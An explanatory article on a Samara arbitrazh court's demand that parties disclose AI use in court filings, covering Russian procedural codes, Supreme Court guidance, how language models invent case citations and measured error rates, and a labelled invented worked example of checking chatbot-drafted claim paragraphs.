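# Disclosure of AI use in documents filed with Russian courts

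## Russian courts, their documents and the errors of chatbots

In late October 2026 the Arbitrazh Court of Samara Region, a state court for business disputes and bankruptcy, began asking parties whether they had used neural networks to prepare their filings, which passages the networks had generated and how the parties had checked them. Life.ru's *Российские суды начали требовать отчёты об использовании нейросетей* (2026) reports that the practice became public on 5 November through the Telegram channel Baza, which had found more than ten court documents with such demands.

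Life.ru's headline refers to "Russian courts", but the article names only the court in Samara, which it describes as one of the first to ask for disclosure of AI use. It reports no nationwide rule for all filings.

### Two branches, two codes

Russia divides civil cases between two branches of state courts. One branch, the arbitrazh courts, hears business disputes and bankruptcies. Arbitrazh judges are state judges, despite the name's resemblance to "arbitration", and Russian has a different word (*treteysky*) for private arbitration. In a typical case from Vologda Region, the court fined the company StroyAktiv, which had sued to recover losses, for citing rulings that are not in the register of arbitrazh cases. The government's daily newspaper, Российская газета, reported the case in *В Вологодской области компанию оштрафовали за выдуманные нейросетью факты в иске* (2026).

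Among other cases, courts of general jurisdiction hear private individuals' civil disputes, such as a divorcing couple's disagreement over how to split their property. Magistrates and district courts are the lower tiers of this branch.

Each branch has its own procedural statute. The Civil Procedure Code governs civil cases in courts of general jurisdiction, and the Arbitrazh Procedure Code governs cases in arbitrazh courts. The two have much in common, but a rule in one does not automatically apply under the other. When an arbitrazh court transfers a case to a court of general jurisdiction, the new judge has to prepare it for trial under the Civil Procedure Code. One Supreme Court (Верховный Суд РФ) sits above both branches. The arbitrazh courts had their own supreme court until 2014, and the present Supreme Court's guidance still refers judges to the former court's rulings that remain in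 force.

### From claim to hearing

Пленум Верховного Суда РФ's *О подготовке гражданских дел к судебному разбирательству* (2026), or "On preparing civil cases for trial", describes in detail how a civil case gets to trial. It is ruling No. 15 of the full Supreme Court, dated 21 May 2026, and covers the Civil Procedure Code.

The case starts with a claim, in which the claimant sets out what the defendant should do or pay and the facts that support the demand. Once the judge accepts the claim, preparation begins. This stage is compulsory in almost every case, including simple ones. The judge issues a preparation order, either separately or in the same document that accepts the claim. The order lists what each party must do, how and by when, and the court sends a copy to everyone in the case. The judge can issue another order later if more is needed.

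The defendant files a response that sets out objections to the claim, and attaches evidence. The preparation order sets the deadline for that evidence, which can be no later than the preliminary hearing or, if there is none, the trial. If the defendant misses the deadline, the court may decide the case on the evidence it already has. Anyone who files evidence must also send it to the other participants early enough for them to read it. Arbitrazh courts work similarly. Under guidance that the Supreme Court publishes on the Arbitrazh Procedure Code, the response and any further evidence are due by the date in the preparation order.

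Other papers follow as the dispute develops. In a motion, a party asks the judge for things such as an expert examination, more time, or help getting a document from a third party. Written explanations add to a party's arguments or answer the other side's. The claimant can also amend the claim. StroyAktiv's missing rulings appeared in such an amendment, which the company filed through the courts' online system, Moy Arbitr ("My Arbitrator"). All of these are procedural documents, and a chatbot can draft any of them.

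During preparation the judge may question the parties and must encourage them to settle. A preliminary hearing comes next if the case needs one, for instance because the defendant argues that the claim is out of time. The judge then sets the trial date. In an ordinary civil case the whole process, including any preliminary hearing, is supposed to take no more than two months, which leaves little time to search for a cited ruling that nobody can find. The judge can allow longer in a complex case.

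A party does not need a lawyer for any of this, and a company in an arbitrazh court can act through its own director. Parties have the right to act through a representative. The Plenum tells judges to explain this right, and the legal requirements for representatives, when preparing a case. The judge also checks the representative's authority, and the power of attorney must expressly mention certain steps. These checks cover who may act for a party, but not who or what wrote the text that the party signs.

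In St Petersburg, a magistrate showed Darya Lebedeva, the head of the city courts' joint press service, a claim over a cancelled Kanye West concert and said that AI had written it. Claims about that concert usually run to three or four pages, but this one ran to seven, according to Российская газета's *Иск по поводу отмены концерта Канье Уэста помог составить ИИ* (2026). Klementiev and Kasatkina, legal scholars at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, also note in *Artificial Intelligence in Courts, Arbitration and Issues of “Hallucinations”* (2026) that litigants now use AI tools to prepare for trial.

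### What a Plenum ruling is

The Plenum is the full Supreme Court. In rulings like No. 15, it tells lower courts how to apply a statute, so that judges in different regions interpret the same article the same way. These rulings do not decide disputes. The Plenum's authority to issue them comes from Article 126 of the Constitution and a 2014 law on the Supreme Court.

A Plenum ruling cannot create a new duty, as a statute passed by parliament can. It explains duties already in the statute, so most paragraphs of No. 15 cite the articles of the code on which they rest. The difference is smaller in the courtroom, because No. 15 instructs judges to follow the legal positions of the Plenum, the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court's Presidium, a smaller body of senior judges. A judge who ignores them risks reversal on appeal. Still, a ruling applies only where the statute it explains applies.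 The only sentence on AI in No. 15 is in its guidance on the Civil Procedure Code, and the court in Samara works under the other code.

The system of guidance also helps to explain why parties cite court decisions. Under ruling No. 15, judges have to identify the applicable law independently and are not bound by the legal references in the parties' papers. But judges are supposed to apply the law uniformly, and in its guidance on arbitrazh cases the Supreme Court tells them to analyse existing case law every time they prepare a case. A party who can cite a higher court's ruling on similar facts therefore has an advantage. A chatbot asked for such a ruling will often produce one, whether or not it exists.

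### How a model produces a case that does not exist

Specialists use the term "hallucination" for false chatbot output that, as Klementiev and Kasatkina put it, appears entirely reliable. The hallucinations that cause the most trouble in court are invented citations, which refer to decisions, rules or quotations that do not exist.

Chatbots' errors about court rulings follow from how language models work. In training, a model predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. The trained model consists of these numbers and does not include a collection of the original documents. It may retain passages that recur thousands of times in the training text almost word for word, but it does not retain most individual rulings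 this way.

Suppose a user asks for a ruling that supports a claim for lost profits. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Arbitrazh case numbers consist of a letter and a court code (А55 for Samara Region), a hyphen, a serial number, a slash and the year. This format occurs throughout Russian legal writing, so the model gets it right, but the serial number is harder. If the training text mentioned one relevant case very often, the model assigns most of the probability to that case's digits. If it did not, the probability is spread across many digits, and the software still picks one because legal texts have a digit at that point. If the serial number has five digits and the model has no information about any of them, the chance of producing the intended case's number is one in 100,000.

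The model then predicts the rest of its answer from text that includes the invented number, so it adds a suitable court, a date in the right year and a quotation. That text also includes the user's argument, and the most probable quotation is one that supports it, so invented quotations tend to fit the argument closely. No step in this process checks the output against a register of real cases.

Looking up the number alone is a weak check. Courts number their cases in sequence, so an invented number will often belong to a real case about something else. American citations, which consist of a volume and a page, have the same weakness. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" whose volume and page lead to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

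If this account is right, models should do worse with court decisions than with statutes, because a code has a limited number of articles that lawyers cite constantly, while most decisions attract little notice. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) is consistent with this. A law graduate checked the authorities cited in the models' written answers and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the laws. The models included OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have since surpassed, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

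### What a legal database changes

The obvious remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a collection of legal texts and then gives the model the passages it found, along with the question. The model can then copy a case number from those passages, which helps a good deal. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools of this type hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58%.

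Errors remain because the search and the writing can each go wrong. The search may miss the decisive ruling or return one on a different point, and the model then bases its answer on the wrong text. Even when the search finds the authoritative document, the model may distort it or stretch it too far, for instance by misstating what a court held, as *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes. A user's mistaken assumption can also remain after the search if the model accepts it instead of correcting it.

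Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight such systems, which paired two search methods with four language models. The 317 expert-validated questions concerned the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 made such a claim in 20.1% of answers with one search method and 36.2% with the other. Most of the faulty claims with the second method were unsupported rather than contradicted, and only 5.3% of answers contained a contradiction.

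A database also does not help a model that does not search it. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, gave them a search tool and counted citations of laws or sections that do not exist. The 13 proprietary models produced few or none. Several small open models rarely or never used the tool, and for some of them about one in five cited sections did not exist.

### A measured error rate

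The measurement by Liu and colleagues is the most useful for court filings because they had models write the kind of document in which invented citations turn up. They gave 92 drafting prompts, modelled on American filings that had already got people into trouble, to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default free version. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up every one in two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

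The early GPT-3.5 models failed on around 25% of citations. The failure rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

These are rates per citation, and a filing usually has several. If each citation is invented independently with probability *p*, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one invented citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten citations, that is about 12% at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Real errors probably cluster in particular documents, which would make both figures somewhat too high. But the test did not count real cases that fail to support the point they are cited for, so it understates the total error.

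The test covers American case law and models about a year older than the Samara demands. The best models in *NitiBench+* almost never invented a section of Thai law, even without a search tool. The 6.57% risk per citation may therefore not apply to a Russian litigant using a current top model. Litigants still face some risk, because case law is harder for models than statutes and many people use weaker or free models.

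As chatbots invent fewer sources, more of their errors come from citing real sources that do not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. In 1.6% of them the provision did not exist, and in 45.2% it existed but did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3% of the time and the worst 23.1%. A clerk who checked only that each provision existed would have missed nearly all of the incorrect citations.

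## What the Samara court asks parties to disclose

According to Life.ru, the Samara court requires a party that used AI in a filing to say so, identify the generated fragments and explain its checks. No standard form exists yet, so parties can word the disclosure as they like.

This account is second-hand, because Life.ru summarised Baza's findings without quoting any of the documents. The outline of the demand is fairly clear, but some details could differ in the court's exact wording.

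### Which documents the demand covers

Life.ru lists claims, responses, motions, written explanations and evidence. Parties or their lawyers write most of these, so it is easy to see what a disclosure would involve. This is less clear for evidence. A contract or an invoice normally exists before the dispute, and parties use AI later, for instance to translate a foreign contract or transcribe a recorded call. Life.ru does not explain which of these uses the court means.

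The list also fits ordinary lawsuits better than bankruptcies, which are a large part of an arbitrazh court's work. In a bankruptcy, creditors apply to have their debts recognised, and a court-appointed manager reports on the debtor's assets. Life.ru mentions neither the applications nor the reports. It would be odd for the court to exempt them, particularly as the lawyer who explained the demand to Baza specialises in bankruptcy, but only the text of an order could show whether it does.

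The court's demand also covers claims, which claimants file before a judge can ask them anything. A claimant who did not expect the question has to reconstruct how the claim was written, perhaps months later and without the chatbot conversation. A defendant can read the demand before writing a response and keep notes on any use of AI. The practice is now public, so claimants in Samara can prepare the disclosure in advance, but Life.ru's account does not suggest that they must attach one before the court asks.

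### Identifying the generated fragments

The request to identify which fragments AI wrote is the most specific part of the demand, and probably the most useful to a judge. Suppose a chatbot wrote one page of a twelve-page claim. If the claimant identifies that page, the judge or a clerk can start by checking the citations on it, rather than treating all twelve pages with suspicion because the claimant said only that AI helped.

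It is also the hardest part to answer accurately. Some people paste in a chatbot's text unchanged, but others write a rough paragraph, have the chatbot improve it, and rewrite half of the result. Life.ru gives no threshold at which such a paragraph counts as generated, and it does not say whether a party must report using a program that only corrected the grammar.

One workable approach is for parties to identify the passages where AI could have introduced errors. These include any passage for which the model supplied a case number, a quotation, a date, a sum or a statement of what the law requires, even if a person later rewrote the surrounding text. Punctuation corrections carry much less risk. This is only a sensible reading of the court's demand, and a judge in Samara might want more or less disclosure.

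Life.ru does not mention the court asking for the chatbot's name, the user's prompts or a copy of the conversation. The name would help a judge estimate the risk of errors, because error rates differ greatly between systems, as the test on Thai law showed.

### Explaining the checks

A party must also explain how it checked the accuracy of the information it gives. Life.ru's wording doesn't make clear whether this means all the information in the filing or only what the network generated. The narrower reading seems more natural, since this requirement comes right after the request to identify fragments.

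In either case the court is asking for a method, with steps that the judge can repeat, such as "We opened each ruling in the register of arbitrazh cases and compared the quotations." Anyone can write "We checked everything," which describes only a result. In September 2026 the Supreme Court similarly recommended that lawyers check documents after using AI, according to Vedomosti's *Верховный суд рекомендовал адвокатам проверять документы после использования ИИ* (2026). The advice followed a case in which one side's representative had cited an AI-generated clarification attributed to a court.

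According to Life.ru, however, the court asks about checking only if a party used AI. The case of StroyAktiv in Vologda shows why this is a weakness. Российская газета attributes the company's missing rulings to a neural network in its headline, but the company told the court that it had copied the case law from open sources on the internet and could not name the source. It also conceded that the rulings had nothing to do with its case.

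A party that copied text could answer the Samara demand, perhaps sincerely, by saying that it had not used a neural network. It would then not have to explain any checks, even though the text might have come from a chatbot that somebody else had used. A verification statement, in which every party says how it checked its citations whether or not it used AI, would cover this case.

### Private use of a chatbot

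Elena Koroleva, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Baza that parties have to notify the court when they use AI to prepare materials they submit. Someone who consults a neural network only to analyse their own situation does not have to report it. Life.ru similarly concludes that the practice does not ban neural networks or oblige anyone to report every chatbot query.

The distinction makes sense. A tenant company may ask a chatbot whether it has any chance of recovering its deposit, decide that it has none, and never sue. Even if it does sue, its private questions are no more the court's business than a conversation with a friend who knows some law. Requiring the company to report them would reveal much about its doubts and strategy without helping the judge find false citations.

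Private analysis, however, often ends up in the filing. Garant.ru's *Правосудие в один клик* (2026) reports that participants in Russian cases have long actively used chatbots to prepare their legal positions. Parties then present these positions to the court. For example, a defendant might ask a chatbot how to resist a claim, and the chatbot might suggest that the claim is out of time. If the defendant then looks up the limitation period in the Civil Code and writes the argument without further help, the response contains the model's idea but no fragment written by the model.

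Under Koroleva's explanation, the defendant might have to notify the court because AI contributed to a document in the case. But if asked to identify the generated fragments, the defendant would answer "none". The defendant could just as reasonably treat the conversation with the chatbot as private analysis and not disclose it. The choice matters little here, since the defendant read the statute before relying on it. It matters more if the chatbot also supplied a case number and the defendant copied it. A case number is a very short fragment, but it is the part most likely to be false, and once it appears in the response it is material submitted to the court.

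Koroleva's explanation is a practitioner's reading. Life.ru does not attribute the distinction to the court, and a judge would not have to follow it. But it is the only explanation of the scope that Life.ru offers, and it fits the list of documents, all of which a party submits to the judge.

According to Life.ru's summary, the Supreme Court's May 2026 guidance for courts that apply the Civil Procedure Code concerns AI used to obtain information about facts. The Samara court's list is broader because it has no such limit, so it would also cover a generated passage of purely legal argument.

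### Request or duty

Life.ru's article describes disclosure sometimes as a request and sometimes as a requirement. The headline says courts have begun to "demand" (*trebovat*) reports, while the opening paragraph says they "may ask" claimants and defendants for the information. Further down, the article says courts "invite" (*predlagayut*) participants to disclose their use of AI, but that participants then "need" to specify the fragments. Life.ru also paraphrases Koroleva as saying that notification is required.

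"Invite" may be closest to the original. The Arbitrazh Procedure Code uses the same verb where it allows a judge to invite parties to submit further evidence, and judges commonly borrow the code's wording in their orders. A party that ignores such an invitation, for example by not producing a delivery note, may lose the case for lack of evidence. This reasoning does not carry over easily to AI disclosures, because a claimant who fails to mention a chatbot still has the same contract, delivery note and legal argument.

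Life.ru does not mention any consequence for failing to say whether AI was used. It says that participants may face court fines for submitting knowingly false information and for abusing their procedural rights, but does not make clear whether this warning comes from the orders, Koroleva or Baza. A party that used a chatbot and writes "we did not use AI" has made a false statement, but a judge would need some other ground, such as an abuse of rights, to fine a party that used one and did not mention it.

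How a judge should interpret silence depends on whom the order addresses. If it requires every party to state whether it used AI, a party that says nothing has not complied, even if it used none. If it addresses only parties that used AI, as Koroleva's explanation suggests, a party that used none does not have to respond, and silence implies that it used none.

### How much the reports establish

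Baza found more than ten documents containing the request, so it is unlikely to be a single judge's passing remark, but it is unclear how common the practice is. One judge could have added a paragraph to a template, or several judges could be following a common policy. The Samara court's case numbers reach five digits every year, so ten orders would be a tiny share of its work. But Life.ru does not say how Baza searched, and the real number could be much higher.

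Life.ru does not say that all the documents came from Samara, and its description of that court as "one of the first" implies that other courts have done the same. It calls the papers only "court documents". A judge would most obviously make such a demand in a preparation order, but could equally make it when postponing a hearing.

A brief search of Russian news and the open web found no text of an order, no case number, no statement by the court and no second court with the same practice. The search did not cover the register of arbitrazh cases, where the orders themselves should be, so the lack of results is weak evidence about other courts and no reason to doubt that Baza's documents exist. All the evidence for the practice comes from one news channel, as retold by one other outlet, and concerns one named court.

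The most reliable details are the court's name, the late October date and the existence of the documents, which Baza could read off the page. The types of document and the three things to disclose are probably reliable too, since Life.ru sets them out specifically and consistently. How strongly the court demands disclosure is much less certain, because that depends on verbs that two sets of journalists may have changed. With a case number, anyone could open the order and settle most of this.

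### A worked example

This case is invented, but the courts in it are real. A supplier in Samara delivered goods worth 2,400,000 roubles. The buyer had to pay by 1 June 2026 but never did. Under the contract, the penalty for late payment is 0.1% of the debt per day. The supplier decides to sue for the debt and the penalty up to 30 October.

The supplier's director writes most of the claim and has a chatbot draft paragraphs 9 to 12, on the penalty. Russian courts can reduce a penalty that is clearly out of proportion to the creditor's loss, so the chatbot writes that 0.1% a day is a normal rate and that courts "consistently" refuse to reduce it. It cites one ruling each from the Eleventh Arbitrazh Court of Appeal, which hears appeals from Samara; the Arbitrazh Court of the Volga District, which reviews cases at the next level up; and the Arbitrazh Court of the Ural District. It also calculates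 the penalty as 364,800 roubles for 152 days.

The director has read about the practice in Samara and adds a sentence at the end of the claim:

> We used artificial intelligence to prepare this claim and have checked all the information in it.

This sentence does not meet the court's demand as Life.ru reports it, because it does not identify paragraphs 9 to 12 or describe any checks. It may also be worse than no disclosure. If the director has checked nothing, the second half is a knowingly false statement to the court.

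So the director starts again and first looks up each ruling in the register by number. A matching number is not enough, so the director also compares the court, date and parties, reads the whole ruling and looks for the words the chatbot quoted. The register also shows whether a higher court overturned the decision.

| What the chatbot wrote | What the director finds | What the director changes |
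|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Court of Appeal upheld a rate of 0.1% a day | The ruling exists, supports the point and still stands | Nothing |
| Ural District court refused to reduce a penalty | The ruling exists, but the court approved a reduction | Removes the citation |
| Volga District court called 0.1% a day customary | No such ruling under the number, the date or the parties' names | Removes the citation and the quotation |
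| Courts "consistently" refuse to reduce this rate | One ruling supports this and one points the other way | Replaces it with a statement about the one ruling |
| Penalty of 364,800 roubles for 152 days | The chatbot counted 1 June, when payment was not yet late | Corrects it to 362,400 roubles for 151 days |

The director may be most tempted to keep the missing Volga ruling, because that court reviews decisions from Samara and its view would carry the most weight. A failed search does not quite prove that the ruling is invented, since the chatbot may have got one digit wrong or the case may be closed to the public. It is therefore reasonable to search again by date, by party and by the quoted phrase. Asking the chatbot whether the ruling is real would not settle the matter, because it would produce its answer in the same way as it produced the citation. If the director still cannot find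 the ruling, the supplier has to remove it even if it might exist, because the supplier cannot tell the court what a ruling says if nobody at the company has read it.

It also would not help to keep the citation and add a note saying "AI supplied the Volga District ruling, and we were unable to find it". The note would be honest and would meet the demand to describe the checks, but the claim would still rely on a ruling that the supplier has good reason to think does not exist. In StroyAktiv's case, the Vologda court stressed that parties may not deliberately cite non-existent clarifications or knowingly give incorrect quotations. Before searching for the ruling, the supplier could have said the citation was a careless mistake, but it could not say so afterwards.

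The change to the penalty reduces the total claim from 2,764,800 to 2,762,400 roubles, and the director has to correct the total wherever it appears, including in the final request to the court. The court fee depends on the amount claimed, so the director should recalculate that as well. The difference is small, but the buyer's lawyer would certainly notice the error, and it would discredit any disclosure saying that the calculation had been carefully checked.

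With these corrections made, the supplier can write something like this:

> A chatbot drafted paragraphs 9 to 12 of this claim, on the penalty for late payment, and suggested the ruling cited in paragraph 11. We wrote the rest. We found the ruling in the register of arbitrazh cases, read it in full and compared the quotation with the original. We recalculated the penalty from the payment date and the rate in the contract.

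Those four sentences cover everything that Life.ru says the court wants. The supplier could add that it removed citations to two other rulings, but it does not appear to need to, because they are no longer in the claim and, under Koroleva's distinction, the discarded draft is the supplier's own affair. The supplier should still keep the draft and the chatbot conversation in case the judge asks how the passage was written.

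The buyer will read the disclosure too, because a claimant has to send the claim to the other side. The buyer's lawyer will probably start with paragraphs 9 to 12, which is another reason to finish the checks before filing.

If the supplier had already filed the uncorrected claim when the court's demand arrived, disclosure alone would not be enough. The supplier would also need to withdraw the two citations in writing, amend the claim to reduce the penalty, and send both documents to the buyer. It would be better to do this at once than to wait for the deadline, since the buyer may be spending time and money searching for the Volga ruling.

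## The legal basis for the demand and its limits

The closest written authority for the Samara demand is one sentence in paragraph 42 of ruling No. 15, the Supreme Court's guidance of 21 May 2026 on preparing civil cases. It requires participants who submit information about facts obtained with AI to tell the court that they used it. The Plenum set no form or deadline for this notice, did not ask participants to explain how they had checked the information, and set no penalty for failing to notify the court.

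The Plenum also cited no article of the Civil Procedure Code to support this sentence, although the sentences just before and after it both refer to Article 55, which defines evidence. It is therefore unclear which existing duty the Plenum was explaining. Life.ru mentions the May guidance as background but does not report that the Samara court relied on it.

### Who has to tell the court

The sentence applies to "persons participating in the case", which the code defines to include the claimant and the defendant, third parties with an interest in the outcome, and the prosecutors and public bodies that sue to protect somebody else's rights. A prosecutor who sues a factory for polluting a river and uses AI to estimate the damage from satellite images has to tell the court, just as the factory would.

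The sentence does not bind experts, witnesses and interpreters because they belong to a separate group, people who assist the court. Omitting experts is surprising, since their reports often decide technical disputes, although a judge can still question an expert about methods. Lawyers are representatives rather than participants, so the duty falls on the client, even if the lawyer did all the work with the chatbot and nobody else knows about it.

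The sentence does not bind judges either, but paragraph 45 has a comparable rule for them. If the parties fail to supply information available in a state register or another database, the judge may look it up but must then announce this to the parties, who can dispute the information's reliability. Under both rules, a party learns where information came from while there is still time to challenge it.

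### What counts as information about facts

Article 55 of the Civil Procedure Code defines evidence as information about facts (*svedeniya o faktakh*). The Plenum used the same phrase and put the sentence in the part of the ruling on evidence, after a list of the permitted kinds: explanations by the parties, witness testimony, documents, objects, recordings and expert opinions. The natural conclusion is that participants have to report AI when it is the source of evidence.

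Under paragraph 8, only the legally significant facts on which the parties base their claims and objections need evidence. For the supplier in the worked example, these are the contract, the delivery and the buyer's failure to pay. The supplier's right to the money does not depend on whether the Arbitrazh Court of the Volga District once called a penalty of 0.1% a day customary. The supplier cites that ruling to persuade the judge about the law. Paragraph 42 therefore does not cover an invented citation of this kind or any purely legal argument.

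Unlike other court decisions, a final judgment in an earlier case between the same parties can establish facts that a later court has to accept, such as that the goods were defective. A party that took its account of such a judgment from a chatbot would therefore be submitting information about facts.

This is a large gap if the aim is to catch chatbot errors. According to Life.ru, the lawyer Elena Koroleva attributed the courts' closer attention to AI to errors in court documents, including invented court decisions, distorted statutes and unreliable information that ends up in case files. The first two are mostly errors about law, which participants do not have to report under paragraph 42.

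Drafting is harder to classify, because the parties' own explanations count as evidence and a claim usually describes the dispute. The classification seems to depend on where the information came from. If a director remembers that the buyer accepted the goods on 12 May and a chatbot only puts this into better Russian, the information came from the director. If the chatbot reached that conclusion by reading 400 emails, the information came from the chatbot, and the company has to tell the court even if the director typed the sentence.

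The Russian wording raises a further doubt that is not visible in English translation. "Obtained" agrees grammatically with "facts", not with "information". Read literally, the duty arises only when AI produced the fact itself, as when software counts the pallets in a photograph. It would then not clearly cover an AI transcript of a telephone call, because the software only writes down what was said in the recording. In Life.ru's paraphrase, the use of AI relates to the information, which would include the transcript. This reading is more sensible, since a wrong word in a transcript can mislead a judge as badly as a wrong count.

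A similar distinction applies to translation. A party that writes its argument in English and has a chatbot translate it has not obtained any facts from AI. When a chatbot translates a foreign contract, however, the judge learns the terms from the translation, so there is a good argument for disclosure. This question should come up less often in arbitrazh courts, because the Arbitrazh Procedure Code requires a properly certified translation of foreign-language documents submitted as evidence.

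The table compares the duty under paragraph 42 with the Samara demand as Life.ru describes it.

| What the chatbot did | Paragraph 42 | Samara demand |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated damage to goods from photographs | Disclose | Disclose |
| Extracted delivery dates from a party's emails | Disclose | Disclose |
| Calculated a contractual penalty | Arguable | Disclose |
| Translated a foreign contract used as evidence | Arguable | Probably disclose |
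| Reworded a party's own account of events | Probably no duty | Disclose |
| Supplied a court ruling as legal authority | No duty | Disclose |
| Wrote a legal argument | No duty | Disclose |
| Corrected punctuation | No duty | Unclear |

### A ruling on the other code

Paragraph 42 does not directly bind the court in Samara, even where the two columns match, because ruling No. 15 interprets the Civil Procedure Code. The ruling's last paragraph repeals the Supreme Court's 2008 guidance on preparing civil cases but not the guidance for arbitrazh courts.

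An arbitrazh judge might try to apply the rule by analogy. Article 3 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code allows this. If no procedural rule covers a situation, the court applies the rule for similar relations, and if there is no such rule either, it acts on the general principles of justice. Article 1 of the Civil Procedure Code has a matching clause, which the Plenum uses freely in ruling No. 15 to borrow from other codes. It cites Article 137 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code on what an order setting a trial date should contain, and the Code of Administrative Procedure on database searches by judges and breaks in preliminary hearings.

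In those examples, however, the Plenum borrowed a statutory article. The Civil Procedure Code has no article on AI for the Samara court to borrow. The Plenum was interpreting the Code's general articles on evidence and good faith, and the Arbitrazh Procedure Code has its own versions of these, so there is little gap to fill.

A better argument relies on the Arbitrazh Procedure Code itself rather than on analogy. Article 64 defines evidence as information about facts, in almost the same words as Article 55 of the Civil Procedure Code. If the Plenum could find a duty to report AI in the civil version, an arbitrazh judge can reasonably find one in Article 64 and the articles around it. Otherwise, a company would have to report an AI damage estimate in a district court but not in an arbitrazh court, which would be strange. This reasoning supports the Samara demand for evidence but not for generated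 text, because the Plenum found no duty to report generated text in civil cases.

### The judge's powers during preparation

For generated text, the judge needs another power, and the most promising is the general power to prepare a case. Under Article 135 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code, the judge can interview the parties about the substance of their claims and objections, invite them to disclose their evidence and add to it by a deadline, and take other steps that help the court hear the case correctly and on time. "Other steps" is open-ended, and a question about AI could fall under it.

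In Ruling No. 15, the Plenum of the Supreme Court interprets the parallel power in civil cases. Paragraph 17 states that the code's list of preparatory steps is not exhaustive and that the judge takes others when necessary. For example, the judge may bring a prosecutor or a public body into the case, or order a search for a missing defendant, where the law provides for it. Judges take these steps themselves, each step has its own basis in the code, and none requires a party to produce a new kind of statement.

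Paragraph 14 partly supports the Samara court's demand. A request for an AI disclosure looks like any other instruction in a preparation order, but the judge is supposed to base those instructions on the claim's subject and grounds. A question about a suspicious ruling cited in one party's response easily meets that test, while a standard paragraph that a court inserts in every order, regardless of the dispute, meets it less well. The Samara paragraph may be a standard one.

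The power to request further evidence is similarly limited. Paragraph 43 allows a civil judge to invite more evidence if the existing evidence is not enough to establish the facts, for example because two documents contradict each other or a single piece of indirect evidence supports only a tentative conclusion. Article 66 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code likewise ties the invitation to circumstances that matter for the decision, which rarely include who wrote a particular paragraph of a claim.

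A judge who cannot find a cited ruling has a firmer basis for asking the party where it came from, because the question concerns a specific part of that party's case. In Vologda, StroyAktiv had to account for four missing rulings that it had attributed to the Arbitrazh Court of the North-Western District. Rossiyskaya Gazeta mentions no AI disclosure in the case file.

### Good faith and the disclosure of evidence

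Article 41 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code obliges participants to use their procedural rights in good faith. This is the obvious basis for requiring an honest answer.

A duty to volunteer the information is harder to derive from good faith. The Plenum's example of abuse, in paragraph 20 of ruling No. 15, is a party that repeatedly files motions purely to delay the case or obstruct the other participants. A chatbot makes this easier. Solovykh's *Процессуальные гарантии защиты прав сторон арбитражного судопроизводства* (Solovykh, 2026), an article on procedural safeguards in digital arbitrazh proceedings, gives the mass filing of identical motions by a bot as an example of abuse. But the abuse is flooding the court, and disclosing that a bot wrote the motions would not make it any better. A single well-founded motion does not become abusive because a chatbot drafted it and nobody mentioned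 this.

The duty to disclose evidence in Article 65 is also of limited use here. It requires a party to show the other participants the evidence it relies on, before the hearing or by the court's deadline. A company that submits an AI estimate of its losses must send the estimate to the other side, but the article does not expressly require it to explain how the estimate was made. To demand that explanation, the judge can rely on Article 71, which requires the court to assess whether evidence is reliable, since this is hard to do without knowing whether an engineer or a chatbot produced the estimate.

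There is no equivalent for legal argument. The judge does not assess the reliability of a legal argument as evidence, and must identify the applicable law independently in any case.

### Asking and refusing

A Samara judge could still reasonably defend the whole demand. One task of preparation under Article 133 is to determine which law applies, and judges draw on the case law that parties cite to do so. An invented ruling wastes their time and may mislead them. Asking where the citations came from directly helps with this task, and an honest party can answer in a few sentences.

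The judge could add that preparation orders already contain questions that are not requests for evidence. In civil cases, the Plenum expects judges to ask which circumstances each piece of evidence can confirm. It also suggests using the preparation order to ask the parties' views on extending the preliminary stage of a complex case. Article 41 also recognises duties that the court imposes on participants, in addition to those in the code.

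A party that wants to refuse would start with the rest of that last provision, which lets the court impose duties only in accordance with the code. Article 125 lists what a claim must contain, including the claimant's demands, the supporting circumstances and evidence, and references to the relevant laws, and Article 131 deals with the response. Neither requires an account of how the author wrote the text. If a judge could demand one under the words "other steps", the judge could also ask whether a junior lawyer wrote the claim or the director used a template, and the lists in the code would mean very little.

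The party could also point out that in May the Plenum of the Supreme Court considered what participants should report about AI and limited the duty to facts. It is odd for a lower court to go further on the basis of similar provisions, especially since the judge has to check the law anyway.

If the representative is an advocate (a member of the bar), they can also object that the law on advocates protects all information connected with the legal help they give a client, which arguably includes how the advocate drafted the claim. This protection does not cover a company director who writes the claim personally, or a representative who has a law degree but is not a member of the bar. It would also be a poor reason for refusing to say whether a cited ruling exists.

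Both arguments are fairly good, mainly because they concern different things. A judge needs very little authority to ask a question but considerably more to punish someone for not answering it. On the best reading of the current code, the Samara court may ask everything that Life.ru describes. A party should answer questions about evidence, because the judge has to assess its reliability. A party that declines to say how its legal argument was drafted breaches no clear provision, provided it does not lie.

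Few parties will want to test this by refusing, because the judge who receives the refusal will also decide the case. Most would rather write a few sentences about their use of a chatbot than begin a commercial dispute by arguing with the judge about Article 125.

### Which consequences have a legal footing

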